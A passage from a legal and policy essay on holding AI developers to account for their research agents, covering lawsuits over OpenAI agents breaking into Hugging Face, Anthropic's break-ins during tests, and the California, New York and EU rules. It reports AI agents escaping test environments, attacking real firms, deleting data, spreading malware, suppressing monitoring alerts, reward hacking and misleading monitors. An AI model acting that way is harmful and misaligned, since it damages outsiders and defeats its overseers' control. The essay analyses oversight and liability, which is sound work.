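LASST wants injunctions, or court orders, against OpenAI. The main one would forbid the company from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, directly or through its agents. OpenAI would also have to stop unlawful or unfair business practices in general. Whitmer told Lotz he hoped an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI.

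The main order adds little to existing law, and judges tend to dislike injunctions that only tell a defendant to obey the law. The word "knowingly" causes the same problem in the order as in the claim. If agents escaped again and nobody at OpenAI noticed until later, the company could say that it had not broken the order.

A judge could write a more specific order. The Unfair Competition Law lets courts issue whatever orders are necessary to prevent an unlawful practice, so a judge could require OpenAI to keep its hacking tests off the internet, or to stop a run as soon as an agent escapes. OpenAI would probably answer that judges aren't equipped to supervise AI research, and that it has already made these changes. The second argument could help OpenAI because courts generally refuse an injunction when the conduct is unlikely to happen again.

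LASST has the stronger case on that last point, because a research model reached the internet again in September and OpenAI found more ways out in its own tests in October.

An injunction would limit research agents in a way that damages cannot, because a developer with enough to gain from research autonomy can treat damages as a cost, while a court order takes the decision away from it. The statutory penalty for intentionally violating an unfair competition injunction is at most $6,000 per violation, but a judge can also punish contempt of court, and few company lawyers would advise a board to disobey a court order. The suit as filed puts much less pressure on OpenAI than an injunction would, adding legal fees and perhaps some embarrassing documents.

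It also came too late to explain the research pauses, which had all begun before LASST filed.

### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim under section 502, but there is no public sign that it has sued OpenAI or settled. In late July its chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The two companies may have settled privately since then.

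Whitmer said LASST acted because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", had not. He cited "structural reasons" but did not explain them in the remarks that Bot Mutiny quotes. Hugging Face was probably reluctant to sue one of the largest AI companies because its business depends on such companies publishing models and data on its site, and because a long lawsuit would be expensive. OpenAI's lawyers would also examine how Hugging Face's credentials had leaked and why its servers ran a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's users might then ask whether it had protected their data properly.

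Hugging Face also had something to gain from cooperation. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that after the attack, OpenAI admitted the company to a programme that gives trusted organisations access to its models for cyber defence. Other companies' models had hindered Hugging Face's investigation because their safeguards couldn't distinguish incident responders from attackers. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* called a lawsuit unlikely, noting that the two firms had spent two weeks praising each other.

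Hugging Face can still bring its claim. Section 502 generally allows three years to sue, so Delangue has until 2029 to change his mind. But liability is a weak limit on AI agents if the only company with a simple claim has good commercial reasons not to sue.

### The suits that followed

Two more suits rely on the same Unfair Competition Law but make broader claims. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. Whitmer and LASST's other law firm, Gerstein Harrow, are among the plaintiffs' lawyers, though LASST is not a plaintiff.

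According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs' list of allegedly unlawful practices includes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. If they won, the order would directly restrict autonomous AI research. But they would have to persuade a judge that automating AI research is unlawful or unfair, which is a much bigger step than applying a hacking law to a hack. No defendant had responded by 13 November.

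On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's health, safety or comfort. Bonta has two advantages over LASST. A state attorney general doesn't have to show lost money, and several of his claims don't depend on whether OpenAI knew about the hack as it happened. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how closely it controlled its tests.

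Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state also seeks $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The total would be $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI, if a court counted each of 80 escapes as one violation, but $2.5 billion if it instead counted a million misled users. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

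### If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems

LASST's main claim would fail if the agents had never left OpenAI's own computers. Section 502 protects owners against access they haven't permitted, and the owner here would be OpenAI. LASST would then have to rely on its claim of unfair practices and persuade a judge that a danger confined to one company's computers was unfair to the public.

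| Possible plaintiff | Agents break into another company | Agents damage only OpenAI's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the computers | Computer crime claim against OpenAI | None, since OpenAI is the owner |
| Advocacy group | Unfair competition claim, if it lost money as a result | Only a doubtful claim of unfair practices |
| State attorney general | Unfair competition and nuisance | Deception, if OpenAI misdescribed its testing; nuisance is doubtful |
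| OpenAI's customers | Depends on whether the accident exposed their data | Depends on whether the accident exposed their data |
| OpenAI's shareholders | Claim against directors who ignored warnings in bad faith | The same claim |

Something similar happened shortly before the break-in, when agents seized administrator control of an internal service on 26 June. OpenAI took the service offline in early July. That accident alone gave outsiders almost nothing to sue over, though it was a clear warning of the attack that followed. Shareholders could in theory sue the directors on OpenAI's behalf, but Delaware law, which would normally apply, requires bad faith, and the state's courts seldom find it.

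Attorney General Rob Bonta's claim about misleading statements is the most promising, because it depends on what OpenAI told the public rather than on whom its agents hurt. But a company could avoid such a claim by promising less. Bonta also has a binding agreement from OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, which requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He could enforce that agreement even if a breach harmed no outsider, but he would first have to learn of the breach. OpenAI published its account of the June takeover only after its agents had attacked somebody else.

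## Anthropic's delegation of research to Claude, and its 2026 incidents

Anthropic has published figures on how much of its AI research it delegates to its model, Claude. In 2026 it also disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Comparing the two records gives some idea of whether a developer delegates less after such accidents.

### How much work Claude does

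Before Anthropic previewed its coding agent in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code that went into the company's products. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to The State of AI. In the registration statement it filed for its share sale in October, Anthropic said Claude made over 90% of code contributions in September. According to Infobae's October report on the filing, engineers contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, and they increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

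Such multiples depend heavily on what a company counts. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had put the increase at eightfold, measured quarterly against 2021 to 2025.

The share of code is also a poor measure of autonomy. On 17 September Anthropic published a better one in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which divides the company's AI research and development by how much of it Claude does. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90%, and did none fully autonomously.

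These categories come from a scale by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person only supervises. This is a large step towards research autonomy but falls short of it, since a person still chooses the goal. Claude may be getting better at choosing too. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

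### How Anthropic measured the 26%

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured automation in its AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from a sample of July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and agents did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated its level of automation.

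A judge built on Claude may share the blind spots of the model it rates. It also has only written records to go on. If two researchers settled the design of an experiment over lunch and Claude then ran it, the records might show Claude doing nearly everything. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the post, says that verifying the figure requires, among other things, having an outsider or another company's model check the judge.

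The rise from under 1% in February to 26% in August is more believable than the figures themselves. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, a constant bias could hardly make an unchanged figure appear to rise that much.

### What people still check

In August about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story on KSL. Software screens every action before the agent carries it out. Of more than a billion decisions that month, the software blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total.

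A second system reads transcripts after the agents have finished. According to IT之家, it flags about 100,000 a week for a closer look, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority, roughly one in 2,000. Researchers also see the results of the tasks they give agents, but people check very few of the agents' individual steps.

The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the screening software misses a lot. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how often the software catches misbehaviour that someone has planted or already identified. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

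### How much faster the research goes

Delegation matters for takeover scenarios mainly if it speeds up research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was twice as fast as it would be without AI.

From mid-August to late October, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Claude's ability at well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought much of the faster improvement was due to help from AI. This is compatible with Anthropic's estimate, because Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared one year with the next.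 More staff or computing could also have contributed to the change METR measured.

METR's involvement is valuable because in May it had judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). One reason was a staff survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions.

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of having an intern-level automated research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later training that teaches it to do tasks. Neither the goals nor the chart gives the share of research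 that OpenAI's models do, so outsiders can't compare either with Anthropic's 26%.

### Four break-ins during tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, covers four cases. All happened during tests of hacking ability built by the same outside partner. In each test, the model was told that it had no internet access and was asked to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. But a misconfiguration had left internet access open, and the models lacked the hacking safeguards that customers' versions have.

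- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.
- An unreleased research model broke into other people's accounts, then stopped when it worked out that they were real.

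Nobody at Anthropic noticed the incidents when they happened. The company began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and announced three of the cases a week later. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained in a letter to the company that the earliest case then known, from April, had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic found the January case only in August, about seven months after it happened.

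Unlike PocketOS, Anthropic learned from another company's accident by searching its own records for similar cases. It eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as these four.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that explanation. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 session with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue the task, and had pursued it recklessly. It found no sign that they had coordinated with other agents or tried to hide anything.

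A case reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also suggests that the misconfiguration was only part of the problem. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

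Other developers had similar accidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's response as of 31 August. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built software that detects an attempt to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Partners must now isolate their tests from the internet by default, tell the model what it may attack, and confirm that each task has a solution.

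Anthropic also paused reinforcement learning for several weeks for unreleased models in its higher-risk training environments. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, described this as a pause in training unreleased models, which sounds broader than Anthropic's account. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed off until someone could review them by hand.

In the change closest to everyday research, Anthropic expanded after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its most capable agents. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on the break-ins, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's written reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. The software that blocks actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. In a simulated version of the incident, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1,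 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

The measures Anthropic announced concern which systems an agent can reach, how the company monitors it and when the software stops it. OpenAI made similar changes after the Hugging Face break-in. None of Anthropic's measures reduced the share of research that Claude may lead.

### Whether delegation slowed

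| 2026 | Work delegated to Claude | Incidents and responses |
|---|---|---|
| January | | Earliest break-in, unnoticed |
| February | Leads under 1% of research | |
| May | Over 80% of merged code | |
| July | | Review begins on the 23rd; three cases disclosed on the 30th |
| August | Leads 26% of research | Some tests and training paused, most resumed by the 31st |
| September | Over 90% of code contributions | Fourth case disclosed on the 9th |

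Delegation continued after the incidents, but the figures can't show whether the incidents slowed its growth. Most of the rise from under 1% to 26% must have happened before Anthropic knew about the break-ins, so it isn't evidence that the company ignored them. But delegation did grow quickly while the company was underestimating how its models could behave.

Of these measures, only the September code figure was taken wholly after the first disclosures. It shows that Anthropic had not gone back to writing its own code. But the share already exceeded 80% in May, so it had little room to rise, and it doesn't distinguish code that a person planned from code that Claude planned. METR's estimate covers the relevant months but compares them with a year earlier. A three-week pause is less than 6% of a year, so that comparison could easily miss it.

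A monthly series of the share of research that Claude leads would be much more useful, and Anthropic has said it will keep publishing its measures. If the share stayed near 26% through the autumn, that would suggest the incidents had some effect. A rise to 40% would make it unlikely that they had restrained delegation much.

Anthropic could also argue that it had no reason to reduce delegation. The break-ins happened when testers told models to hack something, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody gives that instruction. This is a reasonable argument against treating every research agent as a hacker. It is less convincing as a reason to dismiss the risk of recklessness, because a research agent with a difficult goal and a long time to work may also keep trying things that its users would forbid. OpenAI's long-running model did so while working on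 a contest unrelated to hacking.

Anthropic's public statements suggest that it wants to slow down only if others do. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace of AI improvement. Five days later the company wrote that it would expect its delegation figures to change if developers coordinated. In December, Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". A developer could meet that condition and still let Claude lead most of its research, as long as people supervised it. It is hard to decide how much those people would have to check, and even now they read only about 50 flagged transcripts a week.

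### What selling shares to the public adds

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement on 1 June, according to Fortune, before it knew about any of the break-ins. It had disclosed all four by the time it filed the public version in October, ahead of a share listing planned for November. Anthropic had therefore recently had several smaller AI incidents when it warned that insurers might be unable to cover a severe one.

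Such warnings have legal consequences under US securities law. If a registration statement is misleading about something important to investors, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it was careless. Directors can escape liability by showing that they investigated properly, which gives them a personal reason to ask how the company supervises its agents.

A company can also mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let shareholders pursue a claim against Google's parent, Alphabet, which had not updated its warnings about security risks after finding a flaw that exposed users' data. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would have a weak defense if it told investors that its agents "could" enter other companies' systems when it already knew that they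 had.

This duty applies even if research agents damage only the developer's own systems, because shareholders can sue over being misled rather than over the damage. A listed company must also report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data, so it applies more clearly to an agent that seizes control of the company's research cluster than to one that breaks into somebody else's. Most escapes from a test environment would probably not be material to a company this large. State laws such as California's SB 53 impose separate reporting duties.

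The share price may put more pressure on a developer than any lawsuit. In the earlier example, a developer gives up research autonomy worth $1 billion a year only if it would bear a loss above about $100 billion. A court is unlikely to award that much, but Anthropic's shareholders would lose it if an accident cut the share price by slightly more than 10%, based on Fortune's June valuation of $965 billion.

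But investors also value speed, and on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, automating AI research is Anthropic's core business plan. A company that told investors this was its plan and then took research away from its agents might lose more than 10% of its value for that reason alone. Securities law requires the company to be honest about the risk, and full disclosure leaves shareholders less to sue over. The law therefore restricts a developer's statements about its agents much more than the autonomy it gives them.

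### Why internal permissions may be looser

A developer usually knows more about its model than any customer does. Its staff trained the model, can read its logs and can often correct a fault in the next version, so they may feel safe giving it access that a bank would refuse. The incidents weaken this argument, because Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests did not lead it to expect misalignment this severe, and the model's reasoning could mislead Anthropic's monitors.

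The developer also gains more from speed. An agent that saves a bank's engineers a day makes their project cheaper, but saving AI researchers a day may lead sooner to a better agent, which then saves more days. An approval step that a bank would hardly notice can therefore slow AI research substantially.

A model that the developer never sells also has no customers who could leave or send security questionnaires. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an unreleased internal model it did not plan to ship, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

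The same article gives an example of internal safeguards lagging behind the public ones. Anthropic introduced filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025. Customers had this protection throughout, but the filters did not run on contractors' conversations with the models until April 2026. These filters guard against misuse by people, not accidents by agents. In its August post, Anthropic also said it was building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, which implies that employees could do so at the time.

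Anthropic limits its internal agents. For the most autonomous uses, it relies on isolated environments or on the automatic checks in the auto mode its customers use. Software also reviews changes to the company's infrastructure code before they take effect.

### Reasons for greater care

In other respects an AI developer has more to lose from its own agents than an ordinary company does, and it bears most of these losses itself. Its most valuable asset is its models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without paying for the training. An agent that leaks research methods could save a rival months of work. A faulty agent can waste enormous amounts of computing, for example by corrupting a training run that nobody checks until the end.

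Anthropic acted on such risks before it knew about any of the break-ins. In April its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over research where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems holding model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Its reasons included the growth of its own agents and the danger of outside attackers.

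In February Anthropic also threw away three days of expensive training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults. No court or insurer had demanded any of this, so these decisions are some of the best evidence that the argument from corporate caution applies inside an AI developer.

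However, these measures protect Anthropic's property and the quality of its models, and Claude's share of the research rose to 26% while they were in force. A developer worried about theft will contain its agents more securely, but it can then let them do more of the work inside that containment.

Concern for trade secrets also makes it harder for outsiders to check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

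## California's SB 53 and other rules that reach unreleased models

An AI developer can decide how much outsiders learn about its research agents, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence, unless a law requires it to disclose more. Few AI laws do, because most of the duties they impose begin when a company releases a model. One exception is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, but lets them decide how much autonomy to give their agents.

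### Why most duties begin at release

Product law generally assumes that a product endangers people outside the company only after it is sold. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that AI laws inherited this assumption. It fits badly when a company already uses an unreleased model for valuable internal work, such as writing the training code for the model's successor.

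A release also gives regulators evidence that doesn't depend on what the developer chooses to publish, because customers complain, researchers run tests and rivals study the product. A model used only internally produces none of this evidence. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work at the plants, and with medicines, where companies must submit their trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins.

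Even SB 53 requires its main public document, a transparency report, only when a developer "deploys" a new frontier model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party. Giving outside evaluators access doesn't count. Anthropic would never have to publish a report for the model it disclosed in August and did not plan to release.

### Which developers and risks SB 53 covers

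The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train one, so the law can apply well before release. Most duties concerning internal use fall only on large frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

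The computing threshold may already be too high. In December 2026 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. If his figure includes all the computing the law counts, Anthropic could use those models internally without having to report on them. It would still have to report on any larger model it had trained. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

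The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
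- a model evading the control of its developer or user

A research agent that escapes could meet the last condition. The definition doesn't require the damaged property to belong to someone other than the developer, so SB 53 seems to cover some accidents for which no outsider could sue. But a fall in the developer's share price doesn't count as damage, and a gradual loss of control, in which agents build flawed successors over many months, would be hard to describe as a single incident.

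### What developers must tell the state

Each large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use and from models that get around oversight. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally".

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public cannot request these summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their internal-use assessments, but lawmakers dropped that requirement, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

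Under SB 53, the office cannot demand the test results behind a summary or order a pause. A developer could truthfully report that its agents had a great deal of research autonomy, say it considered the risk acceptable, and continue the work.

Developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But most kinds of incident qualify only if they cause harm. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury, and a catastrophic risk counts only once it has caused harm.

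The one exception is a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring. In that case nobody needs to have been harmed, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold. That reading seems right, because the agents carried out a cyberattack with little supervision but injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to have a way to fully shut down a model in place before they began training it.

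A lower reporting threshold would not have revealed the break-in any sooner, because OpenAI announced its role one day after discovering it, and the 15-day reporting period starts only at discovery. Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest break-in. A developer that monitors its agents poorly has less to report under such a rule.

A later case comes closer to the legal definition. OpenAI reported in early October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone's account of California's lawsuit. The case would qualify if the agents had used deception in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The public can't tell whether OpenAI filed an incident report, because those reports are confidential too. The state's first annual summary, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymised, aggregated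 information.

### Employees who report problems

The office sees only summaries, so it will probably depend on employees to reveal misleading ones. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a covered employee for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If the employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

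Large developers must also provide an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously. The person who makes a report gets monthly updates, and the company's directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter. At OpenAI, such a channel might have brought the late-May warnings to people who could act on them, but only if someone had recognised the warnings as signs of a catastrophic risk.

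SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who runs research agents all day may not qualify. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

### The penalty compared with revenue

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to send a summary, making a misleading statement or breaking the company's own framework. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which works out to about $1 million every 13 minutes.

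In the earlier example, research autonomy is worth $1 billion a year to a developer. To cancel that benefit, the state would have to prove 1,000 violations a year and win the maximum penalty of $1 million for each. Lawmakers originally set the maximum at $10 million, which would still have required 100 violations. A developer can also avoid the penalty by filing accurate reports, without taking any permissions away from its agents.

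SB 53 could have more effect through the disclosures it requires. A summary that played down a known danger could be used as evidence in a later lawsuit, and executives who must describe their agents to the state every quarter have to find out what those agents are doing.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not cover the 2026 incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, complaining that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how amendments signed on 27 March brought the act closer to SB 53. Like California, New York will require confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

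New York will set a shorter deadline than California, giving developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Developers will also have to register with the state, which California does not require. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but rises to $3 million for later ones, according to Governor Hochul's December 2025 announcement.

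*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the Act. This may be the most useful difference from California's SB 53. Neither state's law defines "extensive" internal use, and the office might be able to define the term without waiting for lawmakers.

### The European Union's research exclusion

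The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of an AI system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Kwon and Casper argue that a developer cannot use this exclusion to exempt an agent doing AI research in its own offices, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use". On their reading, the exclusion covers work done on an agent before anyone relies on it, but not the work the agent then does.

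A separate exemption covers systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think it protects work such as building a deliberately flawed model to study, but not the use of agents to speed up a commercial product.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models may also fail to reach unreleased models, because those duties begin when the provider places a model on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, partly closes this gap by treating a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. It exempts some purely internal uses, but adds that models with systemic risk, the most powerful kind, should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer could still argue that the duties don't apply to an unreleased model, because recitals guide interpretation without binding courts, and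 Kwon and Casper take much of their reading from a single legal analysis.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with those duties. Signatories assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before release, and reassess it after material changes such as access to new tools. But they must give regulators a detailed report only on models they place on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mostly get a high-level description of the company's procedures, plus reports of serious incidents.

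| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from 2027 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports on internal use | Confidential summaries, normally quarterly | Confidential summaries, normally quarterly | General description of procedures |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
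| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Only the European penalty is large enough to affect the decision rule much. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $1.2 billion, which is more than the benefit of research autonomy in the example. But the penalty is for breaches of the Act, which does not forbid research autonomy.

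### Gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared the wording of the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal law as they stood in January 2026. They asked when the duties in each began, how each dealt with models that change, and what each let regulators find out. They did not investigate what companies were doing, so their study identifies ways a developer could avoid oversight but does not show whether any had done so. It came out before New York finished amending the RAISE Act.

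They found that every framework leaves the boundary between research and internal use unclear. A company can come to depend on an experimental model without anyone making a decision that a regulator would recognise as deployment.

Models in internal use also change between reports. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then adjusts daily in February by fine-tuning it and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be far more capable, but the company need not tell the state until the next summary if it regards each change as minor. Much can happen in that time. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face only about six weeks after the first internal warning in late May.

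Finally, they find that regulators may need information to establish that a company is covered, but cannot demand it until they have established coverage. This matters less for OpenAI or Anthropic, which are known to be large developers, than for a company that trains a powerful model in secret. But even at a well-known developer, the state can't ask about a model it doesn't know exists.

Kwon and Casper describe several remedies without endorsing a particular one. A law could apply once a company relies on a model for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems, or once the model has used a set amount of computing. A computing limit would be easier for regulators to check than the other two conditions, but it would be a less accurate measure of danger. Governments could also require companies to keep continuous logs, inspect those logs, and scale fines to revenue. Banning a developer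 from releasing new models until it complied with the rules on internal use would be the remedy most likely to influence it, because the ban would threaten its sales.

In a 2025 report for Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues proposed that developers test for models that secretly pursue their own goals, write rules on who may use an internal model and for what, and set up an oversight board to approve internal use. They also wanted developers to share key information with selected government bodies and prepare emergency plans with them. SB 53 later made some of this information-sharing mandatory, but it doesn't require an oversight board or limit what an internal model may do.

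### Cost, secrecy and safety research

TechNet and other industry groups opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly. Cost is a weak objection to the law as passed, because a company with more than $500 million in revenue can easily afford to prepare a few confidential summaries a year. Cost is a better objection to continuous inspection, which would need skilled staff at both the company and the regulator.

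Leaks are a more serious concern. A detailed report on research agents could reveal to a rival or a foreign government how a developer trains its models, and a state office holding such reports from every developer would attract hackers. SB 53 deals with this by requiring only summaries and limiting who can read them, but this also makes the summaries hard to verify. Kwon and Casper point out that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle commercial secrets, so governments could do the same for AI, though they would need secure facilities and experts.

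Rules on internal use could also slow safety research, which often requires models without their usual safeguards. A team that had to file an assessment before each test would probably run fewer. But an exemption for safety work would leave a large gap in the rules. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test meant to determine what safeguards a model needed.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before governments choose stricter rules. It says that California still needs better information on serious incidents and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. This is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure, but the law will produce little evidence if the most alarming incident of its first year fell below its reporting threshold.

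### OpenAI's response to the law

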